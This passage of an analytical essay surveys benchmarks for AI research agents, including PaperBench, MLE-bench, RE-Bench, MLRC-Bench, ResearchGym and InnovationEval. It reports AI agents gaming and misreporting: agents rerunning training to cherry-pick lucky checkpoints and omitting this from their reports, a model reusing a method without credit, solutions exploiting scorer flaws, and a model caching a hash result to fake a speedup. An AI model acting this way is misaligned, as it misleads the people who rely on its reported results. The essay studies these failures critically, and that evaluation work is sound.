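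For the human comparison, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in the same environments. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. This is a closer comparison than a Kaggle leaderboard because people and agents worked on the same problems under similar conditions.

METR then compared experts and agents given the same total time. An agent might spend eight hours on one attempt or on sixteen half-hour attempts, and only its best result counts. In most environments the agent can run the scoring program itself, so it can identify its best attempt.

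With two hours in total, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but people made better use of extra time.

These results are for models that are now two years old, so they are weak evidence of whether experts would still be ahead at 32 hours. METR has since included RE-Bench tasks in a larger collection that it uses to estimate the length of tasks agents can complete.

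### The nine stages in each suite

The labels below are an interpretation of the task designs, not the designers' own classification. Each comes with the main reason for it.

| Stage | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied. The description names the goal. | Supplied. Each task is an existing competition. | Supplied. METR chose the seven problems. |
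| Problem framing | Supplied. The evaluator fixes the metric. | Supplied. The organiser chose what to predict and how to measure it. | Supplied. A scoring program defines a better result. |
| Literature review | Open. The agent can use methods it already knows. | Open. Nobody asks the agent to look for earlier work. | Open. No environment asks for a survey of methods. |
| Ideation | Mostly open. Standard methods can pass the 10% threshold. | Mostly open. Known methods can earn medals. | Varies. One environment rules out the usual model design. |
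| Experiment design | Open. One successful change is enough. | Open. One good model can win without any comparisons. | Mostly open. One environment depends on choosing small experiments well. |
| Implementation | Required. The agent has to write or edit code. | Required. The agent has to write a program that makes predictions. | Required. The agent has to improve on working code or models. |
| Running experiments | Mostly required. Most tasks need predictions from a trained model. | Required. The rules forbid the agent to make up predictions itself. | Mostly required. Four environments need a trained model or data from training runs. |
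| Analysis | Open. Nobody checks why a change worked. | Open. The grader sees only predictions. | Mostly open. One environment requires a prediction from earlier results. |
| Reporting | Open. An explanation earns nothing. | Open. The CSV file has no room for an explanation. | Open. The score depends only on the solution. |

None of the three suites scores any stage separately. MLAgentBench records how much time and text an agent uses, but only for the whole attempt.

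Tasks vary in ways the table doesn't show. For instance, MLAgentBench's film review task supplies the ideation, because its description instructs the agent to fine-tune BERT, an existing language model.

Of the environments in RE-Bench, the one about training settings most plausibly requires experiment design and analysis. The agent cannot try the large training run, so it has to choose informative small runs and work out what they imply for the large one, unless a guess from published scaling laws would be good enough.

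The implementation label for MLE-bench needs qualifying. Agents have to process the data, but Chan and colleagues chose competitions with clean, well-documented datasets. They say the benchmark still tests agents on preparing large datasets that combine different kinds of data, on long training runs and on debugging.

*FML-bench* (2025) objects that MLE-bench emphasises data pipelines and submission format, which may distract from understanding machine learning. This was partly true at first, since only 54.9% of GPT-4o's attempts in AIDE and 82.8% of o1-preview's produced a valid file. Formatting matters less now. MARS+ and MLEvolve produced a valid file every time, so their failures to win a medal must have had other causes.

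### What high scores have required

These suites do involve some ideas. MLE-bench agents start without a model and must decide how to approach each competition. Some competitions were open research problems, such as the Vesuvius Challenge, in which teams detect ink in scans of ancient scrolls too fragile to unroll. But an agent can often do well by choosing an existing method. Chan and colleagues found that their agents scored well where well-known approaches worked, but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes.

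Much of the later progress has come from better scaffolds. Famou-Agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in both October and December 2025, yet its medal rate rose from 43.6% to 59.6%. Longer runs also help. PiEvolve, another system on the leaderboard, earned medals in 52.0% of attempts when given 12 hours and 61.3% when given 24.

ScienceFlow's scaffold saves the whole working folder, including code, trained models and scores, whenever the agent produces a result. At intervals, the agent decides whether to continue from its current folder or return to an earlier one, and whether to extend the same approach or try a different one. The scaffold also stops or pauses training jobs that are using too much of the budget.

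The ScienceFlow paper attributes the system's performance to managing saved work, search and computing time in this way. A human researcher does something similar when she abandons a failing approach and returns to an earlier version. But the medal rate does not measure whether the system's new approach was original.

Practice on similar problems can help too. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, which built a store of knowledge by working through 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench, then earned medals in 56.4% of its MLE-bench attempts. This practice was fair, since it excluded the test competitions and human competitors also learn from earlier contests. But it makes a high score weaker evidence that the agent could handle an unfamiliar research problem.

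RE-Bench provides some evidence that agents can do more than reuse standard solutions. One agent wrote a faster GPU kernel than any of the human experts managed in eight hours, although it may have done so by combining known techniques.

Together, these results suggest that high scores require choosing well among possible methods and testing persistently and at length, but they do not establish that agents need original ideas. A variant of the tuning-only experiment by Zhong and colleagues could let the agent use any published method but no new ones, which could help settle whether original ideas are needed.

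### Does improving a metric count as research?

Huang and colleagues would count improving a fixed score as research. They call experimentation a central aspect of machine learning research, and describe a researcher who receives a task, develops a method, tests it and revises it based on the result. An agent that improves an image classifier goes through the same cycle.

History partly supports them. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an image recognition competition whose organisers had already chosen the problem, the data and the metric. AlexNet won by a wide margin, and its success persuaded much of the field to adopt deep neural networks. It seems to count as research even though somebody else had set the problem.

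Chan and colleagues are more cautious about their own benchmark. They point out that real AI research may not begin with a clear problem statement, and that working out which data and metric to use can be part of the problem. The AlexNet example is consistent with this, because it was also research to decide that recognising objects in photographs was worth working on, collect the images and choose a measure of success.

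A second objection is that MLE-bench gives no marks for describing a method or testing the effect of its parts. Researchers usually want to know why a method works so that they can use it elsewhere, but a Kaggle competitor can win by averaging the predictions of ten models without knowing which one mattered. AlexNet influenced other researchers because its creators described the network and tested which parts improved its results.

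Agents that succeed on a metric may also do poorly at research without one. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data.

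Two cases are too few to show how common this failure is, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The failure is still informative because in MLE-bench the organiser supplies suitable data. An agent could therefore be very good at improving a score but still give up on a promising idea because it cannot arrange a fair test.

Improving a metric can be research, and sometimes important research. A high MLE-bench score is good evidence that an agent can build and test models for a well-defined prediction problem. It is weaker evidence that the agent can invent methods, since known ones may be enough, and no evidence that it can choose a worthwhile problem. MLRC-Bench, which uses research competitions from machine learning conferences, is meant to test more directly whether agents can invent methods.

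## Replicating a published paper: PaperBench

In PaperBench, an agent reads a machine learning paper and tries to reproduce its results without seeing the authors' code. The agent has to turn the paper's description of a method into code and experiments, whereas in a Kaggle competition it has to find a method that works.

Replicating a result here means writing new code from the paper's description. Reproducing a result means rerunning the paper's original code, which is easier. Two other benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SUPER, mainly test reproduction.

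### The task and the choice of papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected as talks or "spotlights". The papers cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and language models.

The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities. It can browse the web, but a blacklist bans the authors' code and any other replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs, found violations in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero.

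The agent submits a folder of code with a script called reproduce.sh, which has to run all the experiments. The graders copy the folder to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there. This makes it harder for an agent to pass off old or invented numbers as results. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) points out that an agent's final message is not enough evidence that it has replicated a paper.

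The selection process favoured papers that are relatively easy to replicate. Starace and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers, papers that left out too much detail, and papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human volunteers. The results may therefore not apply to papers with vague descriptions or very large experiments. After these exclusions, they contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

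### Grading with a weighted tree

PaperBench gives each paper its own rubric in the form of a tree, because no single number measures how much of a paper an agent has replicated. The top of the tree is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's core contributions. Branches divide this into smaller requirements, ending in leaves that a submission either passes or fails. An expert familiar with the paper should be able to check a leaf in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, and the agent does not see the rubrics.

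Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. They also gave every requirement a weight for its importance relative to the others on the same branch. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each s is a score between 0 and 1 and each w is its weight. For example, suppose the invented project on long documents became a paper, and an agent tried to replicate it. A very small rubric might look like this:

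| Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare the documents and questions** | 1 | 1 |
| **Implement the method** | 3 | 2/3 |
| Write the small network that picks words | 2 | 1 |
| Train it together with the language model | 1 | 0 |
| **Reproduce the main comparison** | 4 | 1/2 |
| Write the code for the comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Run every version | 1 | 1 |
| Get an accuracy within one point of full attention | 2 | 0 |

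The two unbolded rows under the method give it a score of (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 2/3. The three under the comparison give it a score of (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 1/2. The agent's final score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/2) / 8, or 62.5%.

The weights are a matter of judgment. If the rubric's writers gave the accuracy requirement a weight of 4 instead of 2, the same work would score about 54%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. The weights reflect importance, not difficulty, so a PaperBench score of 60% does not mean the agent has completed 60% of the work.

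A language model grades each leaf, because grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours. In 2025 this model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission.

### Code, execution and results

The leaves come in three types:

- **Code development:** the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something, such as a training method.
- **Execution:** running the script carried out a particular step, such as testing the method on every dataset.
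- **Result match:** the output supports a particular finding in the paper, such as that removing one part of the method lowers its accuracy.

Matching the results would be enough to replicate a paper. Starace and colleagues included the code and execution leaves so that agents could get credit for partial progress. There are 3,674 leaves for code, 4,076 for execution and only 566 for results. These counts do not show how much each type affects the score, because the leaves have different weights and all 20 papers count equally, even though one paper contributes 1,815 of the execution leaves.

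The table shows some of the first results, from April 2025. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent are scaffolds. IterativeAgent prevents the model from stopping early and prompts it to work in small steps. The agents had 12 hours per paper unless the table gives another limit.

| Agent or group | Code development | Execution | Result match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
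| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Human experts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The agents wrote a fair amount of correct code but almost never got it to reproduce the paper's results. Their scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the graders allowed 12 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall despite getting less than 2% each for execution and results, so code seems to carry more than half of the weight.

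The eight human experts had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. The table gives the experts' scores after 48 hours on three of the papers. o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. It was ahead in the first hours, but the experts overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their score comes from the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

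Even the experts matched few of the papers' results, so 100% is not a realistic standard for two days of work. Starace and colleagues do not expect the original authors' code to score 100% either, because it is often incomplete or buggy.

These scores are now history. They describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and show little about what agents can do in 2026.

### Code-Dev and the score of 93%

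Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, not including grading. Starace and colleagues therefore released a cheaper version called PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge marks only the code development leaves. Nobody runs the submission, so the agent does not need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on this version.

In the invented example, Code-Dev would drop the requirements to run every version and to match the accuracy. The comparison branch would then score 1 instead of 1/2, and the agent's total would rise from 62.5% to 87.5% for the same work.

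The newer scores are much higher. In August 2026, Qwen published the following results in the model card (technical description) for its latest model:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

The model card's main table lists the scores under "PaperBench", and only a note below the table identifies them as Code-Dev scores. A reader who misses the note could compare 93.0% with the experts' 41.4% and conclude that the model is more than twice as good as the experts at replicating papers. The fairer comparison is with the experts' 72.4% for code, although that figure covers only three papers and comes from a different judge.

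The increase since 2025 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Qwen used BasicAgent and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the code, whereas o1's 43.4% came from IterativeAgent with o3-mini as the judge. The scaffold alone can change scores substantially. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested o3-mini on five of the papers using PaperCoder, a scaffold designed for replication. o3-mini scored 42.3%, or 53.2% when it also received code from related papers.

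Judging code without running it is also difficult. Starace and colleagues compared their judge with human graders using the F1 score, which equals 1 when the judge makes no mistakes. The judge scored 0.94 on result match leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code development leaves, the only type that Code-Dev uses. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more accurate, but Qwen's model card does not compare Claude's marks with those of human graders.

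Newer models may also have seen solutions in training. The original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and a blacklist cannot stop a model from remembering it. Starace and colleagues thought this probably hadn't affected the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could affect later ones.

Even if the 93.0% is accurate, a high score for code is weak evidence that the experiments would run and match the paper's results. o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.48. The line that Starace and colleagues fitted to those scores would predict about 47% on the full benchmark from 93% on Code-Dev. But it is based on one old model with much lower scores, so it is a poor guide to newer models.

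ARE-bench gives another reason for caution. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Max met every requirement in fewer than 40% of the benchmark's tasks. This standard is stricter than PaperBench's partial credit, and the tasks are different. But execution was among the three hardest of ARE-bench's seven stages for every model tested, and Code-Dev skips execution.

### CORE-Bench and SUPER

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can rerun code that the authors of a paper have published. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty:

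- At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find information in it.
- At the medium level, it receives instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe for installing the necessary software, and has to run the code.
- At the hard level, it has to install the software and work out the right command from a README file.

The agent then answers questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy or the correlation in a plot. It passes a task only if every answer is right. In 2024, the best agent passed 60% of tasks at the easy level and 21% at the hard level. These figures, like the early PaperBench results, are now mostly of historical interest.

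*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for using papers from CodeOcean, a website whose projects are already easy to reproduce. Siegel and colleagues, who built CORE-Bench, chose only papers whose code they could run themselves in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. They saw no need to include papers that fail to reproduce, because they were testing whether agents could run code, not whether papers were correct. But someone checking a new paper doesn't know whether its code works, and has to decide whether a failure is their own fault or the authors'.

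*SUPER* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, uses lesser-known code repositories with little documentation. In its 45 main problems, the agent has to get a repository working and run an experiment, often with a different dataset or model from the one in the documentation. Another 152 smaller problems each cover one difficulty, such as a conflict between software versions. GPT-4o solved 16.3% of the main problems and 46.1% of the smaller ones. The models tested were better at fixing specific errors than at exploring a repository to understand how its code fits together.

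SUPER also records partial progress using "landmarks", such as a message that training has finished. An agent can reach a landmark with the wrong settings, so landmarks show that a step ran but not that it was correct.

### The stages in each benchmark

The labels in this table are an interpretation of the task designs.

| Stage | PaperBench | Code-Dev | CORE-Bench, hard level | SUPER, main problems |
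|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Literature review | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open |
| Ideation | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Experiment design | Mostly supplied | Mostly supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Implementation | Scored | Scored | Mostly supplied | Required, most code supplied |
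| Running experiments | Scored | Open | Required | Required, with some partial credit |
| Analysis | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open |
| Reporting | Open | Open | Open | Open |

PaperBench scores writing code and running it as separate stages, unlike any of the suites based on improving a metric. If two agents write the same code, the one that runs it more successfully gets more marks for execution.

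The label for analysis is the most debatable. One table in the PaperBench paper refers to result match as "results analysis", but an agent can pass a result match leaf by producing the right table without interpreting it. The paper being replicated already states the conclusions, and the judge decides whether the new numbers agree with them. The agent also has to write a README that describes its work, but no type of leaf covers the quality of the writing.

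The agent still has to fill in details that the paper omits, such as how to initialise a network or when to stop training. Filling them in can be a large part of the difficulty. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* reports that code from related papers raised o3-mini's score on one paper from 13.0% to 37.2% in a simple scaffold, but made almost no difference on another.

Fair grading requires designers to remove many of these gaps. If two agents make different but reasonable choices, they may get different results, and the grader cannot tell which is right. PaperBench therefore includes the authors' clarifications. In SUPER, the experts who solved the problems recorded every decision the instructions had left open, and the designers added those decisions to the instructions. These additions make the scores more reliable but remove some of the few design decisions left to the agent. FIRE-Bench,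 by contrast, withholds the experimental design.

### Is replication a test of research ability?

Siegel and colleagues argue that agents must be able to reproduce existing research before they can do new research. New projects usually compare a method with earlier ones, so researchers have to get those earlier methods working. In the invented project, the researcher needs a good model with full attention before she can show that her method is nearly as accurate.

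Replication is also useful in itself. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of the 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible. An agent that could reliably reproduce papers would help authors find mistakes before publication and help journals check what they publish.

Another advantage of replication is that graders can mark it in parts, which shows much more precisely where an agent failed. When an agent fails to win a medal in MLE-bench, readers cannot tell from the score whether it had a poor idea or a bug. In the 2025 PaperBench results, agents could write code for many of the experiments but could not get them to work.

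The main objection to replication as a test is that the answer is already known. *NatureBench* (2026) classes PaperBench, CORE-Bench and FIRE-Bench together as tests based on known findings, and Garikaparthi and colleagues object that replication leaves little room for creative ideas. Knowing the answer also makes the experiments easier. If a paper reports 80% accuracy and the agent gets 60%, the gap shows that something is wrong, and the agent can look for the bug. A researcher who gets 60% when testing a new idea has to decide whether to keep going without knowing whether the cause is a bug or a bad idea.

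Starace and colleagues claim only that a model with a high PaperBench score would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research. This is plausible for the full benchmark, since the agent has to build and run a full set of experiments. But if being able to replicate papers is necessary but not sufficient for new research, low scores are more informative than high ones. The low scores of 2025 were good evidence that those agents could not yet carry out a research project on their own. The high Code-Dev scores of 2026 remove one reason to doubt newer agents, but an agent could achieve them without being able to come up with useful research ideas.

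## Coming up with ideas and methods

Some benchmarks give an AI system only a problem and require it to come up with the method, whereas an agent that replicates a paper gets the idea from the paper. Some designers grade a written proposal, and others have the agent build its method and measure how well it works. The same idea can score well under one of these approaches and poorly under the other.

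### Ideas judged on paper

IdeaBench (Guo et al., 2024) and AI Idea Bench 2025 (Qiu et al.) both start from published papers. In IdeaBench, a language model reads the abstracts of work that a paper cites, but not the paper itself, and proposes research ideas. GPT-4o then ranks these proposals and the paper's own idea on a quality such as novelty or feasibility. The model scores well if its proposals often rank above the paper's idea. AI Idea Bench 2025 covers 3,495 AI papers. It measures how closely a proposal matches the work in the original paper and also judges the proposal against other published work.

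Matching the real paper is a questionable way to judge an idea. In the invented project on long documents, the researcher trained a small network to pick which words to keep. A model that read the same earlier papers might instead propose compressing each page into a short summary, which could work just as well but wouldn't match the paper.

Garikaparthi and colleagues list both benchmarks as tests that rely on an LLM judge and involve no experiments. They object to LLM judges in general because superficial novelty can mislead them and their scores correlate poorly with the results of carrying out an idea.

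In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language-technology researchers each write a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias in language models, and had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

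In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each researcher received a human or AI idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

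A reviewer can tell from a proposal that it combines things in an unfamiliar way, but not whether the combination works. The follow-up involved only 43 projects, and its model dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. It is still a good reason not to treat a high novelty rating as evidence of a good idea.

### MLRC-Bench

In *MLRC-BENCH*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) turned seven competitions from research conferences into tasks that measure agents' ideas by their results. They chose competitions they thought would reward new methods more than careful tuning.

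| Competition | What the method has to do | Time limit for a run |
|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | Combine several language models into one | 1 hour |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | Find the hidden phrases that make a sabotaged model misbehave | 30 minutes |
| Temporal action localisation | Find when each action happens in a video | 30 minutes |
| Rainfall prediction | Predict rain from satellite data | 30 minutes |
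| Machine unlearning | Make a model forget part of its training data | 30 minutes |
| Next product recommendation | Predict what a shopper will look at next | 30 minutes |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | Learn new kinds of image from a few examples | 3.5 hours |

The agent receives a description of the problem, a simple baseline method, and code that loads the data and scores any method with a single command. It can change only the folder that holds the methods, which it tests on a development set of practice examples. It usually has five hours and 50 steps. The graders then take the version that did best on those examples and run it on hidden test data.

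Zhang and colleagues convert each result into a relative improvement:

relative improvement = 100% × (agent's score − baseline score) / (top human score − baseline score)

The score uses RE-Bench's formula, with the best human entry in the competition in place of METR's reference solution. An agent that scores 10% has closed a tenth of the gap between the baseline and that entry. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

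The table shows 2025 results for four of the tasks and the average for all seven. All the agents used the scaffold from MLAgentBench, and the figures are for the best of eight attempts.

| Model | LLM merging | Rainfall | Unlearning | Backdoor | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-exp-1206 | 5.0% | 43.1% | 5.6% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.0% | 31.5% | 6.2% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
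| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 47.5% | −18.0% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| o3-mini | −1.0% | 25.1% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 14.6% | −94.7% | 39.9% | −5.2% |

The best agent closed an average of only 9.3% of the gap, and about two thirds of that came from rainfall prediction. Without rainfall, it would have averaged 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did well on rainfall because similar solutions, such as variants of an image model called U-Net, are easy to find online. If so, the agents made most of their progress on a task that didn't require a new idea.

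Seven tasks are also too few for a reliable ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last because of one failure on machine unlearning, where it treated forgetting the unwanted data and keeping useful knowledge as separate goals. Without that task, it averages 9.7% and gemini-exp-1206 averages 9.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could have predicted these results. They had OpenAI's o1 describe the idea behind each solution and score it from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, rigour and innovativeness. The Spearman correlation between innovativeness and measured performance was −0.06, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and values close to 0 mean that they are unrelated. Letting o1 see the code made little difference.

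This shows that a judge's rating of an idea can't replace running it. The innovativeness ratings from o1 could still be right, since an original method can work badly. The correlation might be higher for a set of solutions that included more good ones, because the solutions here had little success.

In another experiment, GPT-4o received ideas from leading papers and top competition entries, so it only had to implement them. Its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5% because its score on the rainfall task dropped from 47.5% to 12.3%. On the other six tasks, its average rose from −1.6% to 2.1%, entirely because it stopped failing at machine unlearning. With ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, an AI system that builds proposals from related papers, GPT-4o's average across all seven tasks rose from 5.4% to 7.1%.

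Human ideas looked more useful when Zhang and colleagues counted how often at least one of several attempts closed 5% of the gap. By this measure, good ideas raised the success rate, and human ideas raised it more than AI ideas did. Dividing the same number of attempts among one, two or four ideas made no significant difference. A supplied idea may therefore make small improvements more common without raising the best score, especially if it leads the agent away from a familiar method that works well.

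### ResearchGym

MLRC-Bench's competitions date from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may have read about the winning methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in ResearchGym, where the agent has to replace a published paper's missing method. They used papers from 2025 that probably appeared after the training data of widely used models ended.

The five papers are about splitting materials science text into units for a language model, searching for images with text and for text with images, explaining predictions made from time series (measurements taken over time), learning new categories of images without forgetting old ones, and reinforcement learning. Conferences had selected all five as talks, spotlights or highlights. To test the setup, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing methods back and got close to the published scores.

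An agent has 12 to 24 hours on one GPU and can run the grader while it works. Most sub-tasks test the agent's method on a different dataset or in a different setting, and each task has one sub-task as its main target.

An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run also beat the new method in the paper the task was based on, which was about explaining time series predictions and was a spotlight at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours.

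Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar trouble repeating their successes. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the failures to impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, difficulty running several experiments at once, and limits on how much text the models could process at once. The strongest models of 2026 are newer and may succeed more often.

ResearchGym's scores can look higher than MLRC-Bench's because its designers divide the agent's score by the published method's score without subtracting the baseline. If the best older method gets 80% accuracy and the published method gets 84%, an agent that submits the older method unchanged would score 80/84, or 0.95, on ResearchGym's scale and 0% on MLRC-Bench's.

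### InnovationEval

Epoch AI gave newer models far more computing time to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can come up with a technique as useful as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The first version uses a single paper about post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large amount of text. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

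Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 125 times as many as the longest ResearchGym run, and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

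The results both agents reported overstated how well their techniques worked, because the agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs will usually score higher than a single run even if the technique does nothing. The agents' records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's report left out its own.

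Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to invent anything but still fell short of the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. A model given the text of the paper also failed to match the original score.

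These results come from one paper, and some methods may be much easier to rediscover than SDPO. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models would have a year ago. The results are still the most recent direct evidence of how well agents can invent a training method when they have plenty of computing time.

### Familiar techniques and new ones

A high score doesn't show whether an agent invented its method. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this by running seven models three times on each of the 36 tasks in *AutoLab* (2026). As in RE-Bench, the agent starts with a correct but weak solution and tries to improve it, in this case for two to twelve hours. Seven of the tasks involve developing models. The others involve making software faster, solving puzzles and writing programs for GPUs.

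Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 252 solutions, each model's best for each task, into eight categories. They checked by hand every solution that Opus had labelled as a new approach, and only three of the 252 (1.2%) kept that label. The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), was for those that added several established techniques to a standard approach.

The three new approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the models with the highest scores. For instance, in a task to predict the next frame of a video, Kimi based its method on estimates of motion in the picture. According to Li and colleagues, even these three solutions combined familiar components, though in ways that standard approaches do not suggest.

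Another 16 solutions exploited flaws in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. A similar exploit appeared in a separate experiment, in which models took lessons from one task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns data into a short code. It stored the answer during a warm-up period and returned it when timing began. This raised its best score by 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1 without making the calculation any faster.

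The 1.2% figure may be slightly too low. Li and colleagues double-checked only the solutions that Opus labeled as new, so they would have missed any new approach it mislabeled as a combination of old ones. They also didn't apply the same standard to human solutions. Many good papers combine existing techniques, so without that comparison it is hard to know how far below human researchers these agents are.

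The agents also had little reason to be original, since they were scored only on how well their solutions worked, and using a well-known technique is sensible if it solves the problem. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents do to get a high score than of what they could invent if they had to. However, InnovationEval's instructions called for a new technique, and Sol's only improvement still seems to have come from old ones.

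### What the designers still supply

MLRC-Bench, ResearchGym and InnovationEval let the agent choose the method but set most of what comes before that choice. The labels below are an interpretation of the task designs.

| Stage | MLRC-Bench | ResearchGym | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
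| Literature review | Open | Open | Open |
| Ideation | Probably required for a top score | Probably required for a top score | Required by the instructions |
| Experiment design | Open, baseline supplied | Open, baselines supplied | Open, baseline supplied |
| Implementation | Required, much code supplied | Required, much code supplied | Required, some code supplied |
| Running experiments | Required | Required | Required |
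| Analysis | Open | Open | Open |
| Reporting | Open | Open | Open |

The ideation labels are correct only if the agent doesn't already know a method that works. A model that remembers a winning entry or the withheld paper can skip ideation, as GPT-6 Astra partly did. Newer models are trained on newer papers and are more likely to know a working method, so benchmark designers have to keep finding new problems.

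None of the three scores ideation separately. Owen and Bye checked where the agents' methods came from, but their 15% figure still credits Sol with a technique it probably copied. They also read the agents' reports closely, but an honest report wouldn't have raised the measured improvement. IdeaBench and AI Idea Bench 2025 do score ideation, but they don't require anyone to implement the ideas.

An agent in ResearchGym is given a baseline and a metric, choices that researchers often argue about. In the invented project on long documents, the researcher had to decide to compare her method with a random control as well as full attention, whereas the agent takes its comparisons from the paper. The agent also works on a problem that somebody has already solved, so a better method certainly exists. A researcher who has chosen her own problem can't be sure of that, and sometimes she should abandon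 it.

### Weak ideas or weak implementation?

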